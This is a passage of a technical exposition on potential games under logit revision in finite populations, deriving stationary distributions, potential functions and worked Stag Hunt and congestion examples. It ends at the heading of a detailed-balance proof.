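# Potential games under logit revision in finite populations: the stationary distribution and stochastic stability

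## What process is being studied, and does it always have a stationary distribution?

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members play a game repeatedly and adjust their behaviour by simple rules. Examples include commuters choosing among roads and firms choosing among technical standards. In the model treated here, the population is finite. From time to time one agent reconsiders its strategy and chooses again at random, with higher-payoff strategies more likely to be chosen. The population's behaviour then forms a Markov process, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The aim is to find the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run. For potential games, a class that includes many models of traffic congestion, an exact formula gives these shares.

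Game theorists have traditionally predicted behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given the others' choices. They defend the prediction by assuming that players correctly anticipate one another. The economist William Sandholm, in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, finds that assumption untenable when there are many players. Agents in an evolutionary model need to know much less. Sandholm (2015), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, rests the model on inertia, meaning that agents reconsider their choices only occasionally, and myopia, meaning that they respond to the current situation without forecasting.

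### The population and its game

There are $N$ agents, who all have the same $n$ strategies and the same payoffs, so only the number of agents playing each strategy matters. The population state $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists the share of agents playing each strategy. Every share is a multiple of $1/N$, so the possible states form a finite grid. With 100 agents, the grid has 101 points for two strategies and 5,151 for three.

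Payoffs depend on the state. Write $F_i(x)$ for the payoff to strategy $i$ when the population is at $x$. A state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use pays at least as much as every alternative:

$$x_i > 0 \ \text{ implies } \ F_i(x) \ge F_j(x) \ \text{ for all } j.$$

Every game with continuous payoffs has at least one equilibrium if the shares can take any value between zero and one, but that equilibrium may fall between grid points.

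Many games have several equilibria, and the Stag Hunt is a standard example. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, sets it up as follows. Agents meet in random pairs, and each hunts either hare or stag. A hare hunter gets $h$ whatever the partner does. A stag hunter gets $s$, which is larger than $h$, if the partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. Take $h = 2$ and $s = 3$, and let $x$ now stand for the share of agents hunting stag. The expected payoffs are

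$$F_{\text{Hare}}(x) = 2, \qquad F_{\text{Stag}}(x) = 3x.$$

(The second formula lets an agent meet itself, which makes little difference when $N$ is large.) Everyone hunting hare is an equilibrium because a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium because an agent who switches to hare gets 2 instead of 3. There is a third equilibrium at $x = 2/3$, where the two strategies have equal payoffs.

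Suppose that 100 agents revise one at a time and never make a mistake. With 66 stag hunters, the payoff to Stag is 1.98, slightly less than the payoff to Hare, so revising agents switch to Hare until everyone hunts hare. With 67 stag hunters, the payoff to Stag is 2.01, and everyone ends up hunting stag. A difference of one agent in the starting state therefore determines the outcome permanently, and an observer who doesn't know the starting state cannot predict it. The equilibrium concept doesn't resolve this, because all-Stag gives everyone a higher payoff and Hare is the safer choice, but both states are equilibria. If the agents' choices are slightly random, the population cannot stay in any state forever, and we can ask which states it occupies most of the time.

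### The logit rule

A revision protocol is the rule that fixes with what probability a revising agent switches from its current strategy to each other one. Under the logit rule an agent facing payoffs $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ picks strategy $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\pi_j/\eta)}{\sum_k \exp(\pi_k/\eta)}.$$

$\eta > 0$ is the noise level. If $\eta$ is very large, all the exponents are close to zero and the agent chooses almost uniformly. If $\eta$ is near zero, the largest exponential is much larger than the rest and the agent almost always picks the best strategy. Only payoff differences matter, since adding the same amount to every payoff multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. $\eta$ is in units of payoff, so doubling both $\eta$ and all payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged.

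In the Stag Hunt, a mistake at the all-Hare state costs 2 and a mistake at the all-Stag state costs 1. The logit rule gives these chances of making them:

| Noise level η | Chance of picking Stag when all others hunt hare | Chance of picking Hare when all hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.034% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0000002% | 0.0045% |

The mistake that loses more payoff is rarer, and the gap between the columns widens as noise falls. Some models of error lack this feature, and the long-run prediction can depend on whether the model has it.

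The exponential form looks arbitrary, but it follows from a model in which agents always take what looks best to them. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, gives the derivation. At each revision, the agent perceives the payoff to strategy $j$ as $\pi_j + \varepsilon_j$. The shocks $\varepsilon_j$ are independent of one another and follow the double exponential distribution

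$$P(\varepsilon_j \le c) = \exp\bigl(-\exp(-c/\eta - \gamma)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant, put there to make the average shock zero. The standard deviation is about $1.28\,\eta$, so the noise level measures how large the shocks are. The agent then picks the strategy with the highest perceived payoff.

To find the chance that this is strategy $i$, set $Y = \exp(-\varepsilon_i/\eta - \gamma)$. The distribution of the shock makes $Y$ an exponential random variable with mean one. Write $m_j = \exp(\pi_j/\eta)$. Given $Y = y$, strategy $j$ looks worse than strategy $i$ with probability $\exp(-y\, m_j/m_i)$. Multiplying over all the rivals of $i$ and averaging over $y$ gives

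$$\int_0^\infty e^{-y} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-y\, m_j/m_i}\, dy \;=\; \int_0^\infty \exp\Bigl(-y \sum_j \frac{m_j}{m_i}\Bigr) dy \;=\; \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j},$$

which is the logit rule. An outsider who cannot see the shocks will put some of these choices down to error, though the agent has optimised every time. The derivation does lean on the shape of the shocks: normally distributed ones lead to a different rule, the probit. Sandholm also leaves as an exercise a result that sets logit apart. Among all rules that payoff shocks can generate, it is the only one in which each strategy's chance is proportional to some fixed increasing function of its own payoff.

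### From one revision to a Markov process

Each agent has a clock that rings at random times, independently of the others and at the same average rate. Two clocks ring at the same instant with probability zero, so agents revise one at a time. Three things happen at each ring.

1. The clock belongs to a player of strategy $i$ with probability $x_i$, because all agents are equally likely to be next.
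2. That agent looks at the payoffs and picks strategy $j$ with the logit probability, written $\rho_{ij}(x)$.
3. If $j$ differs from $i$, the share playing $i$ falls by $1/N$ and the share playing $j$ rises by $1/N$. If the agent picks its old strategy again, the state stays where it is.

Let $e_i$ be the vector with a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The steps above give the transition law, the probability $P_{xy}$ that the next ring takes the population from state $x$ to state $y$:

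$$P_{xy} = \begin{cases} x_i\, \rho_{ij}(x) & \text{if } y = x + \tfrac{1}{N}(e_j - e_i),\ j \ne i, \\[4pt] 1 - \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} x_i\, \rho_{ij}(x) & \text{if } y = x, \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the Stag Hunt with 100 agents, half of them hunting stag, and $\eta = 0.25$, the payoff is 1.5 for Stag and 2 for Hare, so a revising agent picks Stag with probability 0.12. The number of stag hunters rises by one with probability $0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.06$, falls by one with probability $0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.44$, and stays the same half the time. The population drifts towards Hare, but any single step may be towards Stag.

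In a finite population, an agent who switches strategy changes the state by $1/N$, and so changes the payoffs it is comparing. Under simple payoff evaluation, the agent ignores this and evaluates all payoffs at the current state, as in the calculation just made. Under clever payoff evaluation, it evaluates each strategy at the state that its own switch would produce. A hare hunter in the example would then value Stag at $3 \times 0.51 = 1.53$, and its chance of switching would rise from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent. The existence of a stationary distribution does not depend on which rule agents use, but the explicit formula for potential games requires clever payoff evaluation.

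### Existence and uniqueness

A stationary distribution $\mu$ assigns a probability $\mu_x$ to each state in such a way that a further revision leaves all the probabilities as they were:

$$\sum_x \mu_x P_{xy} = \mu_y \quad \text{for every state } y.$$

If the starting state is drawn from $\mu$, the population's state has distribution $\mu$ at every later time too, although the state itself keeps changing.

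Under the logit rule there is always exactly one such distribution, because an exponential is never zero and so a revising agent picks every strategy with positive probability in every state. In the Stag Hunt at $\eta = 0.25$ the smallest of these probabilities is the 0.034 per cent in the table. Sandholm says that a protocol has full support if, as here, all its choice probabilities are at least some fixed positive number. Full support makes the process irreducible, meaning that the population can get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps.

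In $N$ rings, the population can move from any state $x$ to any state $y$ with positive probability. At most $N$ agents have to change strategy, and there is a positive probability that the next clocks to ring belong to those agents and that each picks the strategy it needs. If fewer than $N$ switches are enough, the agents whose clocks ring in the remaining steps can keep their current strategies. Let $\delta$ be the smallest of these probabilities over all pairs of states. Since there are finitely many pairs, $\delta > 0$.

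Uniqueness follows from a standard argument that compares two copies of the population. The copies start in different states, run independently until they coincide, and move together from then on. If they are still apart at the start of a block of $N$ rings, they meet during that block with probability at least $\delta$. The probability that they are still apart after $k$ blocks is therefore at most $(1-\delta)^k$, which tends to zero, so the starting state has a vanishing effect on the distribution of the state. This distribution also converges, since the second copy can be the same population with a head start. The limit is stationary, and it is the only stationary distribution because copies started from any two stationary distributions would also merge.

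The argument requires only a finite grid and full support, not a potential function. It therefore works for any payoffs, including those of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a population of best responders cycles. However, it gives no useful bound on the speed of convergence. In the Stag Hunt with 100 agents and $\eta = 0.25$, $\delta$ is smaller than $10^{-100}$, so the guarantee allows convergence to take a very long time.

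The stationary probability $\mu_x$ is the probability that the population will be in state $x$ at a sufficiently distant time. It is also the share of time that the population spends in $x$ in the long run, along almost every history. Neither depends on the initial state, unlike the long-run outcome of the error-free process, which could depend on the sixty-seventh hunter.

Without noise, the stag hunt no longer has a unique stationary distribution. Agents who always choose the best strategy never leave all-Hare or all-Stag, so the distribution that puts probability one on either state is stationary, and so is every mixture of the two. Lawrence Blume's *Population Games* (1995) proves more generally that, under error-free revision, the population can never leave a state if and only if that state is a strict Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every agent has a single best choice and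 is making it. A game with two or more strict Nash equilibria has infinitely many stationary distributions. When agents play only with their neighbours on a lattice, as in Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (1993), the population can also get stuck in patterns where strategies differ from place to place, and Blume calls the theory of long-run distributions without noise "typically hopeless".

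Random choice alone does not make the process irreducible, however. Agents who copy someone they meet at random cannot adopt a strategy that nobody plays, so a strategy that dies out never returns, and a population that becomes uniform stays uniform. An imitating population is irreducible only if it has another source of variety, such as agents occasionally choosing a strategy arbitrarily.

### Detailed balance

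Although $\mu$ exists, computing it generally requires solving a system of linear equations with one equation for each state. This is easy with 101 states, but a hundred agents with ten strategies have more than four trillion.

Some processes satisfy a stronger condition that makes the work much easier. The stationarity equations require only that the total flow of probability into each state equal the total flow out. Detailed balance requires the flows to match pair by pair:

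$$\mu_x P_{xy} = \mu_y P_{yx} \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and } y.$$

In the long run the population then goes from $x$ to $y$ exactly as often as from $y$ to $x$. Summing both sides over $x$ gives back the stationarity equation, so any distribution with this property is stationary. A process that has such a distribution is called reversible, because its long-run behaviour is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. This property is useful in practice because each equation involves only two states and fixes the ratio of their probabilities, so one can work across the grid from neighbour to neighbour.

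Consider the first such step in a Stag Hunt with 100 agents, $\eta = 0.25$ and simple evaluation. From all-Hare, the next ring produces one stag hunter with probability 0.000335. From the state with one stag hunter, the population returns to all-Hare if that agent's clock rings next, which has probability 0.01, and the agent then picks Hare, which is nearly certain. By detailed balance, the second state is therefore $0.000335/0.01$, or about 0.034, times as probable as the first. Repeating the calculation for the remaining states gives all-Hare a probability of about 97 per cent and the state with one stag hunter most of the rest. Sandholm computes the whole distribution for this case and finds virtually all of the probability on these two states. All-Stag has almost none, even though it is also a strict equilibrium and gives everyone a payoff 50 per cent higher than all-Hare does.

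That calculation did not need a potential function either, because the game has only two strategies. The states then lie on a line, and the population moves one place at a time. After crossing a gap rightward, the population must cross it leftward before it can cross rightward again. In the long run the flows across each gap are therefore equal, and detailed balance holds under any protocol with full support. With three strategies the states fill a triangle and probability can circulate. A population playing Rock-Paper-Scissors goes round in one direction more often than in the other, so the flows between neighbouring states do not match, even though the total flow into each state equals the total flow out. A unique stationary distribution still exists, but we can no longer calculate it step by step.

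A potential function is a function of the population state whose change equals the payoff gain of any single agent who switches strategies. If a game has one, logit revision with clever evaluation satisfies detailed balance, and so is reversible, even with more than two strategies. The stationary distribution then has an explicit formula with the potential in the exponent.

### Origins

Blume traces the idea of a population behind the game to John Nash's 1950 dissertation, in which participants need not understand the whole game and only gather experience of how well each strategy performs. Dean Foster and Peyton Young brought persistent noise into evolutionary game theory in 1990. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Young, put the noise into individual decisions, as mistakes that agents make at a fixed rate. Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic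 Interaction* (1993) introduced logit revision to the field as log-linear choice, for players on a lattice who interact only with their neighbours. The choice rule belongs to a tradition in psychology that goes back to Louis Thurstone's work of 1927. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of potential games in 1996, for games among a fixed list of individual players. Sandholm's *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2010) gives the version for finite populations of interchangeable agents, where the potential is a function on the grid of population states and agents take into account their own small effect on the state.

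## When does a finite-population game have a potential function?

Suppose one agent switches from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$, which takes the population from state $x$ to $x + (e_j - e_i)/N$. Sandholm calls a finite-population game a potential game if there is a function $f^N$ on the grid of states such that

$$F_j\bigl(x + \tfrac{1}{N}(e_j - e_i)\bigr) - F_i(x) \;=\; f^N\bigl(x + \tfrac{1}{N}(e_j - e_i)\bigr) - f^N(x)$$

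for every state $x$, every strategy $i$ in use at $x$ and every other strategy $j$. The left side is the agent's gain from switching: its payoff afterwards minus its payoff before. One function therefore has to account for the gains of all agents in all states. If such a function exists, it is unique up to an added constant, because a chain of single switches connects any two states.

This condition is demanding when there are more than two strategies. With 100 agents and three strategies, we can choose 5,151 values of $f^N$, but they must satisfy 15,150 equations, one for each pair of neighbouring states.

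The definition relies on clever payoff evaluation, since almost no games would be potential games under simple evaluation. In the Stag Hunt with 100 agents and 50 stag hunters, a hare hunter who evaluates both payoffs at the current state expects to lose 0.5 by switching to Stag. With 51 stag hunters, an agent who switches back expects to gain only 0.47. A potential function would have to fall by 0.5 with the first switch and rise by 0.47 with the second, which is impossible because the second switch restores the original state. Under clever evaluation, the hare hunter expects to lose $2 - 1.53 = 0.47$, which equals the gain from switching back.

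### Named players and the four-step test

Monderer and Shapley's definition applies to a fixed list of players, each with its own strategies and payoffs. A potential is a function $V$ of the full strategy profile, which records who plays what, such that whenever one player changes strategy, $V$ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives an equivalent condition, that each player's payoff is $V$ plus a term that depends only on the other players' strategies. Players cannot influence their own extra term, so they all choose as if they were maximising $V$.

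A population of $N$ identical agents is a game of this kind with $N$ players. If it has a potential $V$, swapping two agents gives another potential, which can differ from $V$ only by a constant. Swapping them again restores $V$, so the constant is zero. $V$ therefore depends only on how many agents play each strategy. This makes it a function of the population state, so the two definitions agree.

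A game can be tested for a potential without guessing one. Suppose players change strategy one at a time until they return to the profile they started from. If the game has a potential, the potential is also back at its initial value, so the movers' gains must sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that it is enough to check cycles of four steps, in which two players each switch and then each switch back while everyone else keeps the same strategy.

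Four steps suffice because we can build a potential by fixing its value at one profile and adding up gains along a path to every other. This works if all paths to the same profile give the same total. We can turn any two such paths into the same path by repeatedly swapping consecutive moves by different players and merging consecutive moves by the same player. Merging leaves the total unchanged, and swapping changes it by the sum around a four-step cycle, which is zero if the game passes the test.

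Rock-Paper-Scissors fails. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and write the first player's strategy first. Start with both players on Rock:

| Step | Who moves | Payoff before | Payoff after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R,R) to (P,R) | First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (P,R) to (P,S) | Second | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| (P,S) to (R,S) | First | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| (R,S) to (R,R) | Second | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The gains sum to 6, so a potential would have to be 6 higher at (R,R) than it is at (R,R).

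The result carries over to a population. Suppose $N$ agents meet at random and an agent may be matched with itself, so that each agent's payoff is its average against all $N$. Let two agents go round the cycle while the others keep their strategies. Their gains and losses against the other agents cancel, as do those against themselves, because each agent returns to its original strategy. Only the payoffs between the two agents remain, and they sum to $6/N$. This is positive for every $N$, so Rock-Paper-Scissors has no potential at any population size. (For logit revision with clever evaluation, the same sums also decide whether the process is reversible.)

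### Two strategies always pass

With two strategies the states lie on a line. There is one equation for each pair of neighbours and only one direct route between any two states, so nothing can conflict. Call the strategies 0 and 1, let $k$ agents play strategy 1, and add up the gains from the left end:

$$f^N(k/N) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \Bigl[F_1\bigl(\tfrac{m}{N}\bigr) - F_0\bigl(\tfrac{m-1}{N}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

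In the Stag Hunt each term is $3m/N - 2$, so if $x$ is the share hunting stag,

$$f^N(x) = N\bigl(\tfrac{3}{2}x^2 - 2x\bigr) + \tfrac{3}{2}x.$$

With 100 agents, the potential is zero when everyone hunts hare, falls to about −65.7 at 66 stag hunters, and rises to −48.5 when everyone hunts stag. All-Hare therefore has a higher potential than all-Stag, even though all-Stag gives agents higher payoffs.

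The construction works for any payoffs, including ones that do not come from pairwise matching, but it requires a single population. Matching Pennies has two strategies, but its players have different roles because one wants to match and the other wants to differ. Each of the four switches in its cycle raises the mover's payoff by 2, for a total of 8.

### Matrix games

Now let agents meet in random pairs and play a game with payoff matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the payoff to strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. With self-matching, $F(x) = Ax$. If $A$ is symmetric, both partners always get the same payoff and the game is one of common interest. Sandholm gives its potential as

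$$f^N(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} N\, x'Ax + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k A_{kk} x_k.$$

To check this, let an agent switch from $i$ to $j$ and write $d = e_j - e_i$. The first term changes by

$$d'Ax + \tfrac{1}{2N}\, d'Ad \;=\; F_j(x) - F_i(x) + \tfrac{1}{2N}\bigl(A_{jj} - 2A_{ij} + A_{ii}\bigr),$$

and the second by $(A_{jj} - A_{ii})/2N$. Together they give

$$F_j(x) - F_i(x) + \tfrac{1}{N}\bigl(A_{jj} - A_{ij}\bigr).$$

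An agent who switches from $i$ to $j$ gains $F_j(x + d/N) - F_i(x)$. The switch adds one $j$ player and removes one $i$ player, so $F_j$ changes by $(A_{jj} - A_{ji})/N$. Since $A_{ij} = A_{ji}$, the two expressions are equal.

The formula is $1/N$ times the sum of the payoffs in all possible matches, counting each pair of agents once and each agent's match with itself once. An agent who switches strategies changes the payoffs only in its own matches, so in a common-interest game the formula's value changes by exactly what the agent gains. Without self-matching, the same reasoning gives the sum over pairs of different agents, divided by $N-1$.

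Symmetry of $A$ is sufficient but not necessary. In the Stag Hunt, Hare gets 2 against Stag while Stag gets 0 against Hare, yet the game has a potential. What matters is whether $A$ becomes symmetric after we subtract an amount from each column, since a column amount depends only on the partner's strategy. Milchtaich (2024), in *Potential in Population Games*, turns this into a test with one equation for every three strategies:

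$$A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki} = A_{ji} + A_{kj} + A_{ik}.$$

With two strategies, at least two of the three indices are equal, so the equation always holds. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the left side is −3 and the right side is 3, and the difference of 6 is the sum found around the cycle.

Sandholm's decomposition paper has another test, which suits large matrices. From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix. The game has a potential if and only if the result is symmetric. For the Stag Hunt,

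$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the means in Rock-Paper-Scissors are zero, so its matrix doesn't change, and every entry off the diagonal has the opposite sign to its mirror image.

### Congestion games

In a congestion game, each strategy $i$ is a route made up of a set $\Phi_i$ of roads. Let $u_\varphi(x)$ be the share of agents whose route includes road $\varphi$, and let $c_\varphi(u)$ be the delay on that road when a share $u$ uses it. The payoff to a route is minus its total delay:

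$$F_i(x) = -\sum_{\varphi \in \Phi_i} c_\varphi\bigl(u_\varphi(x)\bigr).$$

Robert Rosenthal introduced these games for finitely many players in 1973 and proved with a potential that they always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In the present notation his potential is

$$f^N(x) = -\sum_\varphi \; \sum_{m=1}^{N u_\varphi(x)} c_\varphi(m/N).$$

The inner sum adds up the delays that the drivers on a road would each face on arrival if they arrived one after another. When a driver changes route, the roads common to both routes keep the same number of users. Each road the driver leaves loses the last term of its sum, which is the delay the driver was experiencing there, and each road the driver joins gains a term equal to the delay the driver now experiences there. The potential therefore changes by exactly the driver's gain. The argument does not require delays to increase with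 traffic, so it also covers technical standards that become more attractive as more people adopt them.

Monderer and Shapley showed that, conversely, every finite potential game is equivalent to some congestion game. Sandholm (2001), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, points out that the number of roads in their construction grows exponentially with the number of players, so the equivalence doesn't extend to a continuous population.

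### Large populations

When $N$ is large, a single switch barely moves the state, and derivatives can replace differences. In Sandholm's original definition for a continuous population, the gradient of the potential $f$ gives the payoffs:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = F_i(x) \quad \text{for every strategy } i.$$

For smooth payoffs, this is equivalent to externality symmetry:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

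For a potential function to exist, an extra player of strategy $j$ must change the payoff to strategy $i$ by as much as an extra player of $i$ changes the payoff to $j$. Congestion games satisfy this condition because drivers on two routes affect each other only on the roads the routes share, where an additional car delays both groups equally.

Whether a game satisfies the condition can depend on how we write its payoffs. A partial derivative raises one share while holding the others fixed, so the shares no longer sum to one, and the game doesn't define payoffs there. In the Stag Hunt, we can write Hare's payoff as $2$ or as $2x_{\text{Hare}} + 2x_{\text{Stag}}$, which are equal in every possible state. Stag's payoff is $3x_{\text{Stag}}$, so its derivative with respect to $x_{\text{Hare}}$ is 0. The derivative of Hare's payoff with respect to $x_{\text{Stag}}$ is also 0 under the first formula,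 so the game satisfies the condition, but it is 2 under the second, so the game violates it.

Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, removes the ambiguity by constraining only payoff differences:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = F_j(x) - F_i(x) \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

This matches the finite definition, which also concerns only gains from switching. The corresponding test uses only changes that can occur in a population of fixed size. Write $\partial/\partial(e_j - e_k)$ for the rate of change as agents switch from $k$ to $j$. A smooth single-population game has a potential if and only if

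$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial (e_j - e_k)} + \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial (e_k - e_i)} + \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial (e_i - e_j)} = 0$$

for all strategies $i$, $j$ and $k$ and at all states. When $F(x) = Ax$, this is the three-strategy equation for matrix games.

Milchtaich criticises the gradient definition as too narrow, arguing that it admits a symmetric game with two strategies only if both players always get equal payoffs. That is correct if payoffs outside the set of states follow the matrix formula, as in the second way of writing Hare's payoff. But the Stag Hunt passes the older gradient test when Hare's payoff is written the first way, and Sandholm proved that a suitable extension exists for every potential game. The definitions therefore cover the same games when the population size is fixed. The objection still matters in practice, because a game that fails the test with one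 extension may pass with another. Sandholm keeps the stronger condition for games in which agents may stay out and earn zero, because payoff differences among the active strategies do not determine whether an agent should take part.

The finite and continuous potentials are related by $f^N(x)/N \to f(x)$. In the Stag Hunt, $f(x) = \tfrac{3}{2}x^2 - 2x$, and $f^N$ exceeds $Nf$ by $\tfrac{3}{2}x$. For a symmetric matrix, $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x'Ax$ and the leftover is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k A_{kk}x_k$. In a congestion game an integral replaces Rosenthal's inner sum:

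$$f(x) = -\sum_\varphi \int_0^{u_\varphi(x)} c_\varphi(z)\, dz.$$

If the delay functions are smooth, the difference $f^N - Nf$ is about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\varphi \bigl[c_\varphi(u_\varphi(x)) - c_\varphi(0)\bigr]$. These terms arise because an agent's own switch changes the payoffs. They stay the same size as $N$ grows, so they become negligible relative to $Nf$ but do not disappear from $f^N$. They also depend on the matching rule, so whether agents can meet themselves may affect which state a small population favours.

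Convergence of $f^N/N$ does not by itself make the payoffs converge. Suppose we add 1 to $f^N$ whenever an even number of agents play the first strategy. Divided by $N$, the addition vanishes, but it changes the gain from switching to or from that strategy by 1 at every population size. Sandholm's 2001 paper therefore requires the slopes to converge too: the difference between $f^N/N$ and $f$ must change by at most $K^N$ times the distance between two states, where $K^N$ tends to zero. The paper then writes each payoff as the potential with the agent present minus the potential with the agent absent,

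$$F_i(x) = f^N(x) - f^N\bigl(x - \tfrac{1}{N}e_i\bigr),$$

after extending $f^N$ to populations with one member missing. This is a difference over a step of length $1/N$, and in the limit it becomes the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$.

### Weighted and ordinal potentials

The potentials so far are exact, meaning that the change in the function equals the gain. Monderer and Shapley also defined two weaker kinds. With a weighted potential, player $p$'s gain is $w_p$ times the change in the function, where $w_p$ is a positive number that may differ between players. With an ordinal potential, the change only needs to have the same sign as the gain.

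Weighted potentials are useful when there are several types of agent. If some commuters mind each minute of delay twice as much as others, Rosenthal's sum is a weighted potential, with weight 2 for the first group and 1 for the second. If all agents have the same type, they share one weight, and multiplying the potential by it gives an exact potential.

The gap between ordinal and exact potentials is much larger. Suppose we add 10 to the payoff of Paper and 20 to the payoff of Scissors in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Switching from Rock to Paper, or from either to Scissors, now always raises a player's payoff, so $x_{\text{Paper}} + 2x_{\text{Scissors}}$ is an ordinal potential. There is still no exact potential, because the bonuses cancel around the cycle and the gains still sum to 6 rather than 0. The original game has no ordinal potential either, because all four switches in its cycle are profitable,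 and an ordinal potential would have to increase at each switch yet return to its starting value.

An ordinal potential can identify equilibria but cannot rank them. In the Stag Hunt with 100 agents, any function that falls for the first 66 steps from all-Hare to all-Stag and rises for the remaining 34 is an ordinal potential. If it falls by 1 and rises by 1 at each step, all-Stag ends up 32 below all-Hare. If it falls by 1 and rises by 10, all-Stag ends up 274 above. Under an exact potential, all-Stag is always 48.5 below all-Hare, and the stationary distribution under logit revision depends on such differences.

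### Equilibrium and welfare

A state that maximizes $f^N$ is an equilibrium, because no switch can raise $f^N$ and so no agent can gain by switching. The grid of states is finite, so a maximum always exists, and every finite-population potential game has an equilibrium. Agents also reach an equilibrium if they make only profitable switches, because each switch raises the potential and there are finitely many states.

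By the same reasoning, local maximisers (states with no neighbour where $f$ is higher) are equilibria, and in a finite population they are the only ones. In a continuous population, Sandholm shows that the equilibria are the states that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, which can include minima. The Stag Hunt's mixed equilibrium at $x = 2/3$ is such a minimum. It has no counterpart among 100 agents who take account of their own effect. With 66 stag hunters, a hare hunter gains 0.01 by switching to Stag, and a stag hunter gains 0.02 by switching to Hare. However, Milchtaich proves that if $f$ is concave, every equilibrium is a global maximiser. Congestion games with increasing delays have this property.

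A state that maximises the potential need not be good for the agents, because the potential counts the gain to the agent who switches and leaves out the effect on everyone else. For example, the Stag Hunt's payoffs are the sum of two parts. The first is a common-interest game that pays 2 each to two hare hunters, 1 each to two stag hunters, and nothing to a mixed pair. The second pays 2 to anyone whose partner hunts stag. No agent can increase its own payment from the second part by switching, apart from the negligible effect of being matched with itself, so the first part determines all the incentives. Hare is the better convention in the first part, but adding the second makes all-Stag the better outcome overall.

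Traffic gives a similar result. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes $u$ hours when a share $u$ of them uses it. The potential rises by $1 - m/100$ when the $m$-th driver joins the second road, so it is highest when 99 or all 100 drivers use that road, and every driver then travels for about an hour. If the drivers split evenly, the average travel time would be 45 minutes. Each driver who joins the second road slows down all the others on it but doesn't take that delay into account when choosing.

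In some games the potential does track welfare. When players are matched at random and partners always receive equal payoffs, $f$ is half the average payoff. Sandholm shows that the potential also tracks welfare in congestion games if all roads are equally sensitive to traffic, meaning that every delay has the form $\alpha_\varphi u^k$ with the same exponent $k$. The potential is then minus the total delay divided by $k + 1$, and with $k > 0$ the equilibrium traffic pattern minimises total delay. The two-road example does not meet this condition because one road has exponent 0 and the other has exponent 1.

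Even when potential and welfare agree, an equilibrium may be only a local maximum of both. In one of Sandholm's examples, partners each get 1 if they both choose the first strategy, 2 if they both choose the second, 3 if they both choose the third, and nothing if they choose differently. A large population in which everyone plays the first strategy is in equilibrium, though each agent would earn three times as much if everyone played the third.

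## Why is the stationary distribution exponential in the potential?

Suppose that $N$ agents revise one at a time by the logit rule, with clever payoff evaluation, in a game with potential $f^N$. The stationary distribution is then

$$\mu_x = \frac{1}{K^N}\cdot\frac{N!}{\prod_k (Nx_k)!}\cdot\exp\bigl(f^N(x)/\eta\bigr).$$

Sandholm states this theorem for a family of protocols that includes logit. The exponential factor increases with the potential, and more steeply when noise is low, because raising the potential by $\eta$ multiplies this factor by $e$. The multinomial weight $N!/\prod_k (Nx_k)!$ is the number of ways to assign strategies to named agents that give state $x$, so it is larger when agents are spread across strategies than when they all play the same one. The normalising constant $K^N$ is the sum of weight times exponential over all states. Adding a constant to the potential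 does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every term and $K^N$ by the same factor.

### Four hunters

Suppose four agents play the Stag Hunt at $\eta = 1$, and each meets only the other three. When $k$ agents hunt stag, each earns $3(k-1)/3 = k-1$, and each hare hunter earns 2. The $k$-th agent to switch from Hare to Stag therefore gains $k - 3$, so the potential changes by −2, −1, 0 and 1 in turn as the number of stag hunters rises from zero to four.

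| Stag hunters | Ways to choose them | Potential | Ways × exp(potential) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.541 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 | 0.299 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 0.199 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.062 |

The fourth column sums to about 2.175, which is $K^N$, and dividing by it gives the probabilities.

At this noise level, the population spends less time at all-Stag than in the state with three stag hunters, so all-Stag is not a local peak of the distribution even though it is a strict equilibrium. The potential is higher by 1 at all-Stag, which multiplies its probability by 2.7, but any of the four agents can be the lone hare hunter, which multiplies the probability of the three-stag state by 4.

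The matching rule matters when there are so few agents. If agents could also meet themselves, a lone stag hunter would earn 0.75 instead of 0, and the potentials would be 0, −1.25, −1.75, −1.5 and −0.5. The probability of all-Hare would fall from 46 to 21 per cent, and the most likely state would have a single stag hunter, at 24 per cent.

### Proof by detailed balance

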